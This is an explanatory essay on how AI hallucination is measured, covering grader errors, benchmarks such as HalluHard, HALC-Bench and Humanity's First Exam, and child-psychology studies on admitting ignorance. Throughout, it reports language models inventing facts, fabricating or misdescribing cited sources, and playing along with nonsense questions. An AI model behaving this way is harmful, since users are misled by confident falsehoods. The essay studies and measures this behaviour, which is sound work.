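Grading mistakes have a similar effect. On a 100-question test, each correct answer marked wrong lowers the index by two points, because the model loses the point it earned and another as a penalty. If the grader marked 3% of correct answers as wrong, GPT-5.5's index on the original test would fall by about 3.4 points, while its hallucination rate would hardly change. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate on version 1.1 would rise from 11% to about 15%, because the model gives so few wrong answers that a handful of grading errors makes a large difference.

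Artificial Analysis has changed its grader twice, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and then, in August 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the August update moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. This is weak evidence about how much AA-Omniscience scores changed, because AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of the index at the time. If a model's accuracy and its non-hallucination score (100% minus its hallucination rate) had both risen by five percentage points, the index would have risen by only 0.6 points.

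### Questions seen in training

A model that has seen the benchmark's questions and answers in training can score well without knowing much else about the subject. To reduce this risk, Artificial Analysis published only 10% of the original questions and then removed those from version 1.1, which has a new public set.

When version 1.1 came out, the company compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample, but it can't rule out contamination in later models, because the public set was new. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would be good evidence that a later model had been trained on the public ones.

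### Prompts that change how often models abstain

A hallucination rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, its hallucination rate on SimpleQA, calculated with the AA-Omniscience formula, rose from 25% to 98%.

The AA-Omniscience prompt instead encourages models to abstain, by telling them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. GPT-5.5 still had a hallucination rate of 86%. The prompt also asks for the answer alone, which may discourage hedging, because a model that follows it strictly can't add "but I'm not sure". Anyone comparing two models, or a model with a child, needs to encourage both equally to abstain.

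### What the rate means for a user

GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. It answered 37% of all questions wrongly on this test, which is deliberately difficult. If it got 95 out of 100 easier questions right and the 86% rate still applied to the other five, the user would get about four false answers. The rate might not apply, though, because easier questions could produce a different mix of errors and abstentions, and a model with search would look up many of the answers.

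The hallucination rate comes closest to the chance of a false answer when the model can't answer any of the questions correctly. With no correct answers in the formulas, the rate is the share of all questions that get a false answer. Questions about a chapter of *Doctor Fry* that the model hasn't read are like this. But the questions in AA-Omniscience have findable answers, so a model's rate there doesn't measure how often it would review a chapter it had never seen.

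## Checking long answers, cited sources and conversations

A chatbot answer several paragraphs long is usually partly right, so a grader splits it into single claims, looks for evidence on each, and marks each as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are bad.

### Ten claims about a bridge

Suppose a model writes: "The Forth Bridge is a steel railway bridge over the Firth of Forth in Scotland. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. Baker slept badly the night before the opening, which the Prince of Wales performed in 1892. It became a World Heritage Site in 2015."

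This passage contains ten claims. Four are in the first sentence (steel, railway, Firth of Forth, Scotland), and the names of the two designers are two more. The grader can mark these six as supported, along with the Prince of Wales opening the bridge and the World Heritage date. The year given for the opening is contradicted, because the bridge opened in 1890. Baker's bad night is unverifiable unless there is a record of it, such as a diary.

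The hallucination rate is 10% if only contradicted claims count and 20% if unverifiable ones count too. If the model adds ten safe claims, such as that Scotland is in the United Kingdom, the stricter rate falls from 2 in 10 to 2 in 20, or 10%, but the reader still gets the wrong year and the invented night. The rate also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If the two designers count as one claim, the stricter rate for the original paragraph is 2 in 9, or 22%.

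A tester should therefore also report the number of bad claims per answer and how much of the information the user wanted was in the answer.

This method became common with FActScore in 2023 and SAFE in 2024. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. A language model extracts the claims, writes Google queries for each one, and decides after five searches whether the results support it. But SAFE receives only the short snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table on page 14 of a document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

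Search snippets are good enough for checking claims about well-documented subjects, but current models rarely make mistakes about those subjects. On LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, the GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% even without search.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard as a harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 on legal cases, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with between 5 and 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text of the answer.

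The grader, GPT-5-mini with search, checks that each claim's source exists and matches the details in the citation, and that the source supports what the model attributed to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Unlike SAFE, the grader can open web pages and PDFs and read the relevant passages.

Under these strict rules, a claim fails if its source supports only part of it, and a citation can fail because of a wrong page number. A true statement attributed to the wrong paper also counts as a hallucination. The rates therefore measure grounding (whether the cited source supports the claim), and the share of statements that are false is probably much lower. But the grader skips claims without a citation and expressions of uncertainty, so some false statements are not counted.

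To save money, the researchers scored only 100 of the 250 conversations in each of the three citation fields, with up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and field. They argue that taking a fixed number of claims from each answer reduces the problem of uninformative answers, but padding an answer can still reduce the number of bad claims in the sample. Five random claims from the ten-claim paragraph about the bridge would include an average of one bad claim, compared with 0.5 from the padded version.

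Code seldom cites sources, so for programming questions the grader reads the whole answer and looks for packages that don't exist, impossible installation commands and invented functions. An answer with even one such error counts as a hallucination, so the programming column in the table shows the share of answers that are hallucinated, while the other columns show the share of claims.

| Hallucination rate, % | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
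|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1 | 61.8 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 |

Fan and colleagues didn't test Gemini with search because their grader couldn't open the links it returned. All these models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts the results with a claim by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate.

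Search halved Claude's average but didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming both went up slightly.

Larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones, with average rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. More reasoning had a less consistent effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's rate stayed at about 45% from low effort to high, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. At the same rate, a longer answer contains more hallucinated claims.

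### Real sources that don't support the claim

The overall rate combines two kinds of failure that search affects very differently: claims that fail the source check, and claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Fan and colleagues report the first rate for research questions, and subtracting it from the overall rate gives the second.

| Research questions, per 100 claims | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
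|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6 | 46 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7 | 23 | 70 |

With search, GPT-5.2 made far fewer errors in its references, but it misdescribed real sources as often as it did without search. Misdescribing a real source is arguably the worse error, because a reader who looks up the source will find that it exists and may not check what it says. Looking up an invented paper turns up nothing, which makes the reader suspicious.

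Fan and colleagues give a likely reason for this. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model could confirm that a paper existed without reading it. Claude also cited more encyclopaedia articles than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Claude's rate may therefore be lower partly because it chose sources it could read more easily.

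The CiteVQA test removes the problem of access by giving the model the PDFs. It has 1,897 questions on 711 documents, which average about 41 pages, and the model must point to the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the answer. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone, but 59 when the citation also had to be right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on the combined measure, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 22.5.

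Models often answer correctly but cite the wrong place, even when given the right document. A wrong citation does less harm than a wrong answer, but readers can't use unreliable citations to catch errors.

### Errors over several turns

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer is based on the whole conversation so far. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (20%) later. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

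Repetition does occur, but for most models it looks too rare to explain much of the increase. A model could also build on an earlier error without citing the same reference again, which this count would miss. Another possible cause is that the later questions are harder. In the legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask a follow-up that is "specific and focused on legal precedents", and specific questions need more obscure facts. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues found that later questions were narrower and left less room for invention.

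Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model the third question in a new conversation, reworded to make sense by itself. If the rate stayed just as high, the cause would be the question rather than the conversation history.

### Answers based on a supplied document

In a document-faithfulness test, the model has to summarise a text or answer questions from it. The grader checks the reply against that text alone. Google's FACTS Grounding is one such test. A reply passes only if it properly answers the request and the document supports everything in it. If replies didn't have to answer the request, a model could pass by copying one sentence from the document.

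Vectara, an AI company, runs a leaderboard for summaries. It replaced the original documents with a larger, harder set to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model can do well on these tests and still be unreliable when answering from memory, because the document supplies the facts. If the critic had pasted in the cricket chapter of *Doctor Fry*, GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have summarised it without inventing much. Conversely, if a document says the Forth Bridge opened in 1892, a model that corrects the year to 1890 is right about the bridge but unfaithful to the document. Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the document.

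Google's wider FACTS Leaderboard combines document tests with questions answered from memory and questions answered with search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. That article is an AI-generated summary of Google's paper and carries a warning that it may contain errors. A combined figure like this can't show whether a model is unfaithful to documents or lacks knowledge.

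### Questions with false premises or missing material

The *Doctor Fry* question is one of several tests in which the right reply is to point out a problem with the question or a gap in the material. The problem differs from test to test, and the same model can do very well on one and badly on another.

BullshitBench has 100 questions about software, finance, law, physics and medicine that sound plausible but make no sense. One question is how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. The grader records whether the model clearly pushes back, partly pushes back or accepts the nonsense. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 pushed back on roughly 45% of the questions and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on about 35%. Anthropic's Claude models led the ranking.

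HALC-Bench tests missing material. The model gets a long text and a question about a metric that the target document doesn't contain, and it fails if it makes up evidence for the metric. Dilmegani, in *HALC-Bench*, gives these scores on its 204 questions as of August 2026:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (agentic) | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% |
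| GLM-5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |

Fable's top result isn't quite comparable with the others because it is labelled "agentic", which indicates that Fable worked in several steps, probably with tools. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on about 38 questions and GPT-5.5 on about four.

In HALC-Bench, GPT-5.5 almost never invents a figure that is missing from a document, yet it accepts more than half of the nonsense questions, at least in part. It also gives wrong answers to 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it doesn't get right. These results are compatible because the model can search a document and find that the figure isn't there, whereas it has to reject the user's assumption in a nonsense question and rely on memory for a trivia question.

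The *Doctor Fry* question doesn't fit either test exactly, because it made sense and the chapter exists, but the model had no text to search. The closest published test is a smaller experiment in the HalluHard paper, with 350 short questions. Some were about things Fan and colleagues had invented, such as an artwork called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". Others were about real but obscure things, such as "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, or a research paper with six citations. In art and research, the questions took the same form for invented and real subjects, such as who made the work or which journal published the paper.

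The models abstained more often on the invented subjects and gave false answers more often on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because the training text contains just enough about an obscure real subject to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing consistent about an invented one. This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that errors are hardest to detect when a model has learned something about the subject. *Doctor Fry* is a real but little-known book, so it belongs with the obscure subjects.

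These tests should also include questions that have answers. A model that replied "that isn't in the document" every time would get a perfect score on a test that asked only about missing metrics.

### How often automatic graders are wrong

In the HalluHard study, checking ten answers by hand took around ten hours because the two annotators first had to understand the cited papers. The answers contained a little over 120 claims. At that speed, checking the roughly 4,500 claims in one model's legal, research and medical answers would take about 375 hours. Language models do the grading instead, and they make mistakes.

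Fan and colleagues' grader agreed with humans 97.0% of the time on whether a source exists and matches its citation, and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supports the claim. SAFE agreed with them 81.8% of the time on the second question, a difference of about half a dozen claims. On 100 legal claims, a human checker agreed with the grader on 94% of the sources and 86% of the contents. Those two percentages may be a little high, because the checker was shown the grader's verdict and asked whether they agreed.

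The two annotators agreed on only 92.5% of the content decisions. One wanted the source to use the claim's terms, and the other accepted the same idea in different words. The automatic grader was inconsistent in the same way. It rejected a claim about the psychologist Carol Dweck's book on learning because the book didn't include the claim's example questions for a physics class, while the humans were satisfied that the idea was hers. But it accepted a general rule about puns that the human checker couldn't find in the court's opinion in a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri".

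To see what such errors do to a score, suppose the grader gives the wrong verdict on 12% of claims, whether or not they are supported. The measured rate is then

measured rate = 12% + 0.76 × true rate

A model that never hallucinated would score 12%. Models with true rates of 10% and 30% would score 19.6% and 34.8%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to about 15, but the better model would still come first.

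The ranking is more likely to be wrong if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose 30% of the claims from each of two models are unsupported, and the grader misses 12% of these for both. It wrongly rejects 10% of the supported claims from the first model and 15% from the second, perhaps because the second cites long papers instead of encyclopaedia articles. The measured rates are then 33.4% and 36.9%, a gap of 3.5 points between equally good models. Claude and GPT-5.2 did cite different kinds of sources, so the grader's error rates could easily differ between them.

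Chance adds more uncertainty. With 1,500 independent claims and a rate of 30%, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. But the claims come from only 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. In the worst case, each conversation counts as a single observation and the standard error is about 4.6 points. The standard error for the difference between two models ranges from roughly 1.7 to 6.5 points.

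The 23-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 on research questions with search is too large for either problem to explain. The 0.1-point gap between Claude and Gemini without search is too small to show a difference, and a tester should be wary of any gap below about ten points unless people have checked a sample of the verdicts for each model. The ten-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on BullshitBench calls for the same caution, because with 100 questions each score has a standard error of about five points.

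## Testing whether easy questions are answered correctly every time

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question. A correct answer shows that the model can get the question right, but not that it will do so every time. This matters most for easy questions, because people rarely check the answers.

### One right answer is weak evidence

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets all *k* attempts right is

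*p*ᵏ

A model with a 99% chance of answering correctly on each attempt gets ten out of ten about 90% of the time, but a hundred out of a hundred only 37% of the time. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates also compound over the steps of a longer task. A program that gets each step right 97% of the time will fail a 23-step task more often than not.

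A tester usually has the opposite problem of working out *p* from a run of correct answers. A common standard is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. After one correct answer, *p* could be anything above 5%. After ten in a row it could still be as low as 74%, and it takes about 300 in a row to show that *p* is at least 99%.

To avoid asking the same question 300 times, testers pool many questions. But the formula can then give badly wrong results, because some questions are harder for the model than others. In the invented examples below, three models answer 100 questions ten times each, and each model's average accuracy is 99%.

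| Chance of a correct answer | Accuracy per attempt | Questions right all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on every question | 99% | about 90 |
| 100% on 98 questions, 50% on two | 99% | about 98 |
| 100% on 99 questions, 0% on one | 99% | 99 |

Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, as in the lower rows, because the cause is often the same on every attempt. A model receives the same picture each time, or the same chunks of the word "DEEPSEEK", and only the random choice of words differs. The average doesn't show how much the errors cluster, so a tester has to repeat the questions and count how many the model gets right every time.

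*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) sets an even higher standard, under which a model passes a benchmark only if it scores 100%. The hardest benchmark a model passes marks its "reliability frontier". Six of the benchmarks cover mathematics, from single operations to high-school problems. The researchers first revised the benchmarks, since one wrong answer in the key would make a perfect model fail. But by the 5% standard, a model that answers all 200 questions on a test correctly could still have an error rate of about 1.5%.

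### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts in 136 families of four, on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one prompt, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). In another, it is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

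The researchers began with social media posts about models failing simple tasks, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail it.

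Models should score higher on easy questions in general than on this exam, because it consists of easy questions, and variations on them, that some model had already answered incorrectly. The selection may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which could tilt the exam slightly towards the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models took the first two places, but nobody has shown that the selection helped them.

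Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The model has no web search and can't run code.

The researchers sampled each prompt six times. The usual way to get a score for four attempts from six is to calculate the share of all possible sets of four that contain no error. If five of the six answers are right, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no error, so the prompt scores a third. DeepMind probably did something similar, because the leading score of 92.4% doesn't correspond to a whole number of families (92.4% of 136 is 125.7).

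OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when every answer in a family had to be right. Gemini 4 Carbon was the lowest of the five at 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

The models look nearly perfect when one success in four attempts is enough. All of the top five then score 100%, and none of the twelve models that Kelly and colleagues plot, including the weakest, scores below 98.5%. (Press reports differ slightly. Rojas gives the top five's average as 85.6%, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, gives 99.3% as the lowest one-success score, possibly for a different twelve models.)

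These near-perfect scores probably overstate what the models can do, because a model with four attempts can often be right by luck. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question has a 94% chance of being right at least once, and guessing among four plausible numbers of mugs has a 68% chance.

Astra's errors are strongly clustered. If they were independent and equally likely on every prompt, Astra would get all 16 answers right in 0.978¹⁶ of the families, or about 70%, but it did so in 92.4%. Its 97.8% accuracy and the 92.4% figure would both fit a simple pattern in which Astra always gets about 126 families right and gives wrong answers 29% of the time in the other ten. The true pattern is surely messier, but a user could ask Astra many easy questions without an error and then find one that it gets wrong every few attempts.

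Many of the difficult questions involve pictures. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, including 31% for misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% for miscounting objects. Since 316 of the 544 prompts have an image, models made on average at least about twice as many errors on a prompt with an image as on one without. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual problems than with text and symbols.

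With only 136 families, the standard error of Astra's score could be as high as 2.3 points. DeepMind calculated its margins of error by resampling whole families, which makes sense because a model that fails one prompt in a family will often fail the others too. The 12-point gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real, but a gap of two or three points would mean little.

### Who has taken the exam

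Some of these questions may be harder for adults than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that four people independently answered each seed question and DeepMind kept a question only if at least three of them got it right. They averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. With four answers to each of 136 questions, that works out to 86 questions that all four people got right and 50 that one of them got wrong.

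The selection rule slightly inflates the human score. If every person had an 87% chance of answering each question correctly, the questions that survived the rule would average about 91%. Astra's 97.8% is higher than the human score even without correcting for this. The comparison isn't exact, because the models also answered the variations, but it is not evidence that the best models do worse than people on these questions in a single attempt.

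The human figure covers single attempts, so comparing it with Astra's 92.4% can't show whether people are more consistent. Someone who miscounts the mugs once might count them correctly on the next 15 attempts, or might misunderstand "at the front" and get them wrong every time.

There is no sign that any children took the exam. Rojas, discussing Kaggle's announcement, mentions models "failing a task that a child could complete", and his later article has a similar phrase. Both phrases describe the questions, and both are doubtful for young children. A five-year-old might well count the mugs, but the neon sign question requires reading, finding the third letter of each word and separating the answers with semicolons. If adults got 9% of the questions wrong, young children would presumably do worse.

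### Questions that people rated easy in 2024

A 2024 study in Nature by Zhou and colleagues did measure which questions people found easy. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the participants were 189 people in the US and UK aged 19 to 78, so again none were children. The participants' ratings let the researchers compare the questions people expected to be difficult with those the models got wrong. The questions covered arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as putting a list in alphabetical order.

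The models failed on some questions that people rated easy, so users couldn't pick a level of difficulty below which they could trust every answer.

The models studied are now outdated. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* lists three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM. GPT-4 was the most advanced OpenAI model included. Larger and later models gave more correct answers, but they also declined fewer questions, and they often gave wrong answers where smaller or earlier models had declined. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, said the models were "answering almost everything these days".

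Volunteers also judged whether the models' answers were right, and typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones. The comparison with toddlers depends on how often people believe false answers, and this experiment measures that directly. The rate may be higher in everyday use, because the volunteers knew that their job was to look for errors, while most users just want an answer. Newer models' mistakes may also be more convincing. Without a similar experiment on children's answers, there is nothing to compare the figure with.

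The trend towards answering everything has since partly reversed. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of questions from memory, while OpenAI's earlier o3 declined only 1.9%. GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted and o3 on 58.2%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 56 correct and 31 wrong answers, while o3 gave about 57 correct and 41 wrong.

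The reversal is not uniform, since the later GPT-5.5 seldom abstained on AA-Omniscience. On easy questions, Google says that leading models improved significantly on Humanity's First Exam in the six months before its release, but they still fail some of them, so the problem Zhou and colleagues found remains.

### When an inconsistent answer is also a hallucination

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 ten times and gets the correct answer, 408, nine times and 418 once. The model is inconsistent. Testers who count every false statement presented as fact as a hallucination would include 418, but those who use the word only for invented facts or sources would call it a miscalculation.

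Some failures on Humanity's First Exam involve no false statement. A model that answers correctly nine times and replies "I don't know" once is inconsistent but hasn't misled anyone, yet it would presumably fail under the rule of 16 correct answers. The exam also has 52 prompts that test whether a model follows strict instructions about what to leave out or how to format its answer. A reply could fail one of these by listing the right things in the wrong format. The exam's failure rate is therefore not a hallucination rate.

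A model can also hallucinate consistently, for example by naming Edison as the inventor of the telephone every time. GPT-5.6 Sol hallucinated almost as consistently in its reviews of the unread chapter of *Doctor Fry*.

Counting slips and stable errors separately is useful because they need different remedies. If a model has a 90% chance of getting a sum right and its slips are independent, taking the majority answer from three attempts raises the chance to 97%, and five attempts raise it to 99%. The same method would not correct a model that consistently names Edison as the inventor of the telephone. On the cricket chapter, it would pick whichever invented verdict came up most often.

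## What young children say when they do not know

The critic who tried GPT-5.6 Sol on *Doctor Fry* thought a toddler would mislead less, partly because the toddler might say "I don't know". Psychologists have been asking children unanswerable questions for decades, partly because police and courts need to know when a child witness is guessing.

Hughes and Grieve (1980), in *On asking children bizarre questions*, asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as whether red is heavier than yellow. The children mostly answered, though the seven-year-olds queried the questions more often than the five-year-olds did. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?*, therefore go slightly too far in taking the results to suggest that children neither ask for clarification nor show any uncertainty. *Children's requests for clarification in investigative interviews about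 suspected sexual abuse* (2016) cites several later laboratory studies in which children also answered nonsensical and unanswerable questions and rarely asked what the questions meant.

A child who says that red is heavier than yellow might well answer a question about a headmaster's cricket too. But the question about colours is unusually easy to answer because it needs only a "yes" or "no", and it may not be complete nonsense to a child. Adults call colours warm or loud, and a child could take "heavier" to mean "darker".

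### Yes/no questions and open questions

In *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000) asked children aged five to eight a mixture of sensible and silly questions. Half of each kind were closed, needing only a "yes" or "no", and half were open. *From the archive* (Waterman, 2024), a short piece looking back on the research, gives "What do feet have for breakfast?" as an example of a silly open question.

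The children tried to answer three-quarters of the silly closed questions but only a small proportion of the silly open ones. When the researchers asked the same children three weeks later to judge which questions were sensible and which were silly, the children were nearly always right. So most of them could recognise a silly question when asked to look for one, even though they had earlier answered "yes" or "no" to such questions.

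All the silly closed questions in that experiment compared two things, such as the jumper and the tree, so the comparison might have prompted children to answer. A second experiment included closed questions without a comparison. Children tried to answer those too, but few tried to answer the open questions.

Refusing to answer a nonsensical question, such as what feet eat, is a little different from admitting ignorance of an ordinary fact. *Interviewing children and adults* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) tested 128 children aged five to nine and 23 adults by telling them two short stories and asking sensible questions about them. The stories contained the answers to only half of the questions, and both groups did almost perfectly on that half. When an open question had no answer in the story, most children and most adults correctly indicated that they didn't know. When a closed question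 had no answer, most children said "yes" or "no", and so did just over a fifth of the adults.

The news site IVN describes what seems to be the same experiment and puts the children's figure at 76%. In its example, a family drives to the beach and has lunch, and one question is whether they drank lemonade, which the story doesn't mention. Answering "yes" takes no effort, but a child bluffing on "What did they drink?" would have to think of a drink, which may be one reason fewer children bluff on open questions.

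In *Indicating when you do not know the answer* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2004), 149 children aged five to nine watched a staged event and then answered questions about it, including some they had no way to answer. They again admitted ignorance more often on open questions than on closed ones, and also did so more often when the interviewer had been absent from the event. A child may reasonably assume that an interviewer who was there knows the answer.

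By these results, the *Doctor Fry* prompt had an easy format, since children do best on open questions. But the critic claimed to have just finished the chapter, which made the prompt harder, because children are less willing to admit ignorance to someone who was there and knows what happened.

### Telling children that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer

All the children in these experiments were at least five. The closest thing to a direct test of the critic's remark about toddlers is an experiment by Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013), reported in *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*. They tested 30 children at each age from two to five, and 30 adults. An experimenter did six things with everyday objects, such as rolling a ball, and asked three questions about each action, such as "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I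 twireno the ball?" The last verb is made up. The experimenter told participants three times during the session that they could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

None of the two-year-olds said "I don't know" to any of their 18 questions. One three-year-old did, along with four of the four-year-olds and ten of the five-year-olds. "I don't know" made up 1.6% of the children's answers. Even if all of these answers were to questions with made-up verbs, the children would have said it to about 5% of those questions, compared with 43% for the adults.

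The younger children tended to say "yes" whatever the question, while the older ones tended to say "no" to the made-up verbs. "No" is easier to defend than "yes", because someone who has never heard of twirenoing can fairly deny having seen any. The adults also answered more than half of these questions with something other than "I don't know". The experiment may therefore be a little harsh on the five-year-olds.

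Permission to say "I don't know" worked better with slightly older children and sensible questions. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, interviewed six- and eight-year-olds about an event in their classroom. Instructions before the interview led the younger children to say "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions, without reducing their correct answers to the others. In a second experiment, letting the children first describe the event in their own words increased "I don't know" answers to unanswerable yes/no questions, perhaps because they had just gone through what they remembered and could tell that the detail was missing from it.

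In research on interviewing maltreated children summarised by Palo Alto University, telling children that they could say "I don't know" reduced both inaccurate and accurate answers. The university's *Color coding, numbering, and "Wh"- questions in child interviews*, on a 2021 study of young maltreated children, also describes encouraging "don't know" answers as a difficult way to improve children's performance. Small language models showed the same trade-off when Jha and colleagues rewarded them for abstaining.

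### Knowing that it is one of three toys

A child may also find it hard to say "I don't know" because she thinks she does know. Psychologists test this with the partial-knowledge task. An experimenter shows a child several toys, such as a lion, a bear and a sheep, then puts one in a box without letting the child see which. The experimenter then asks the child whether she knows what is in the box. The right answer is "no", because she knows only that it is one of the three.

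Young children do well on two easier versions of the task. They correctly say they know which toy is in the box if they watched it go in, and correctly say they don't know if they saw no toys beforehand and heard only that something is inside. But Rohwer, Kloo and Perner reported in 2012 that when children have seen the possible toys without seeing which one went in, they often claim to know which it is and name it with conviction, up to the age of about six. In the first experiment of *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026), three-year-olds admitted ignorance in only 22% of these partial-knowledge trials. Kim, Paulus, Sodian and Proust found 30% in a similar test in 2016.

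Children may judge whether they know by whether an answer comes to mind. If they have seen a lion, a bear and a sheep, "lion" comes to mind easily, but nothing does if they have seen no toys. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar-looking mistake when it invented an answer about a half-familiar name, although it declined a question about an unfamiliar one. This similarity is no reason to think the causes are the same.

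Children also overclaim about things other than boxes. Meyer and colleagues cite older work in which children claimed to have understood instructions that made no sense, or to have always known a word they had only just learned.

### Three-year-olds who admit it

Meyer and colleagues suspected that the standard task underestimates what children can do. The adult who asks where the toy is has just hidden it and obviously knows the answer, so the question is a kind of test. They instead gave the child a partner who needed help.

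The box had three sides, one with a clear window, one with a blurred window and one opaque. One experimenter hid a toy animal in it and left. Depending on the trial, the child sat at the clear window or at a side where she couldn't tell which animal it was. The partner, a second adult, had to name the animal to win a sticker and asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" If the child named an animal without saying whether she knew, the partner asked, "Do you know this?" The partner always followed the child's advice and won the sticker only if it was right.

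| Age and number of children | Who asked | Where the child sat when she couldn't tell | Admitted not knowing | Denied knowing when she could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (32 children) | partner who needed help | blurred window | 81% | 2% |
| 5 (32 children) | partner who needed help | blurred window | 61% | 6% |
| 3 (32 children) | partner who needed help | opaque side | 63% | 3% |
| 3 (33 children) | the adult who hid the toy | opaque side | 45% | 5% |

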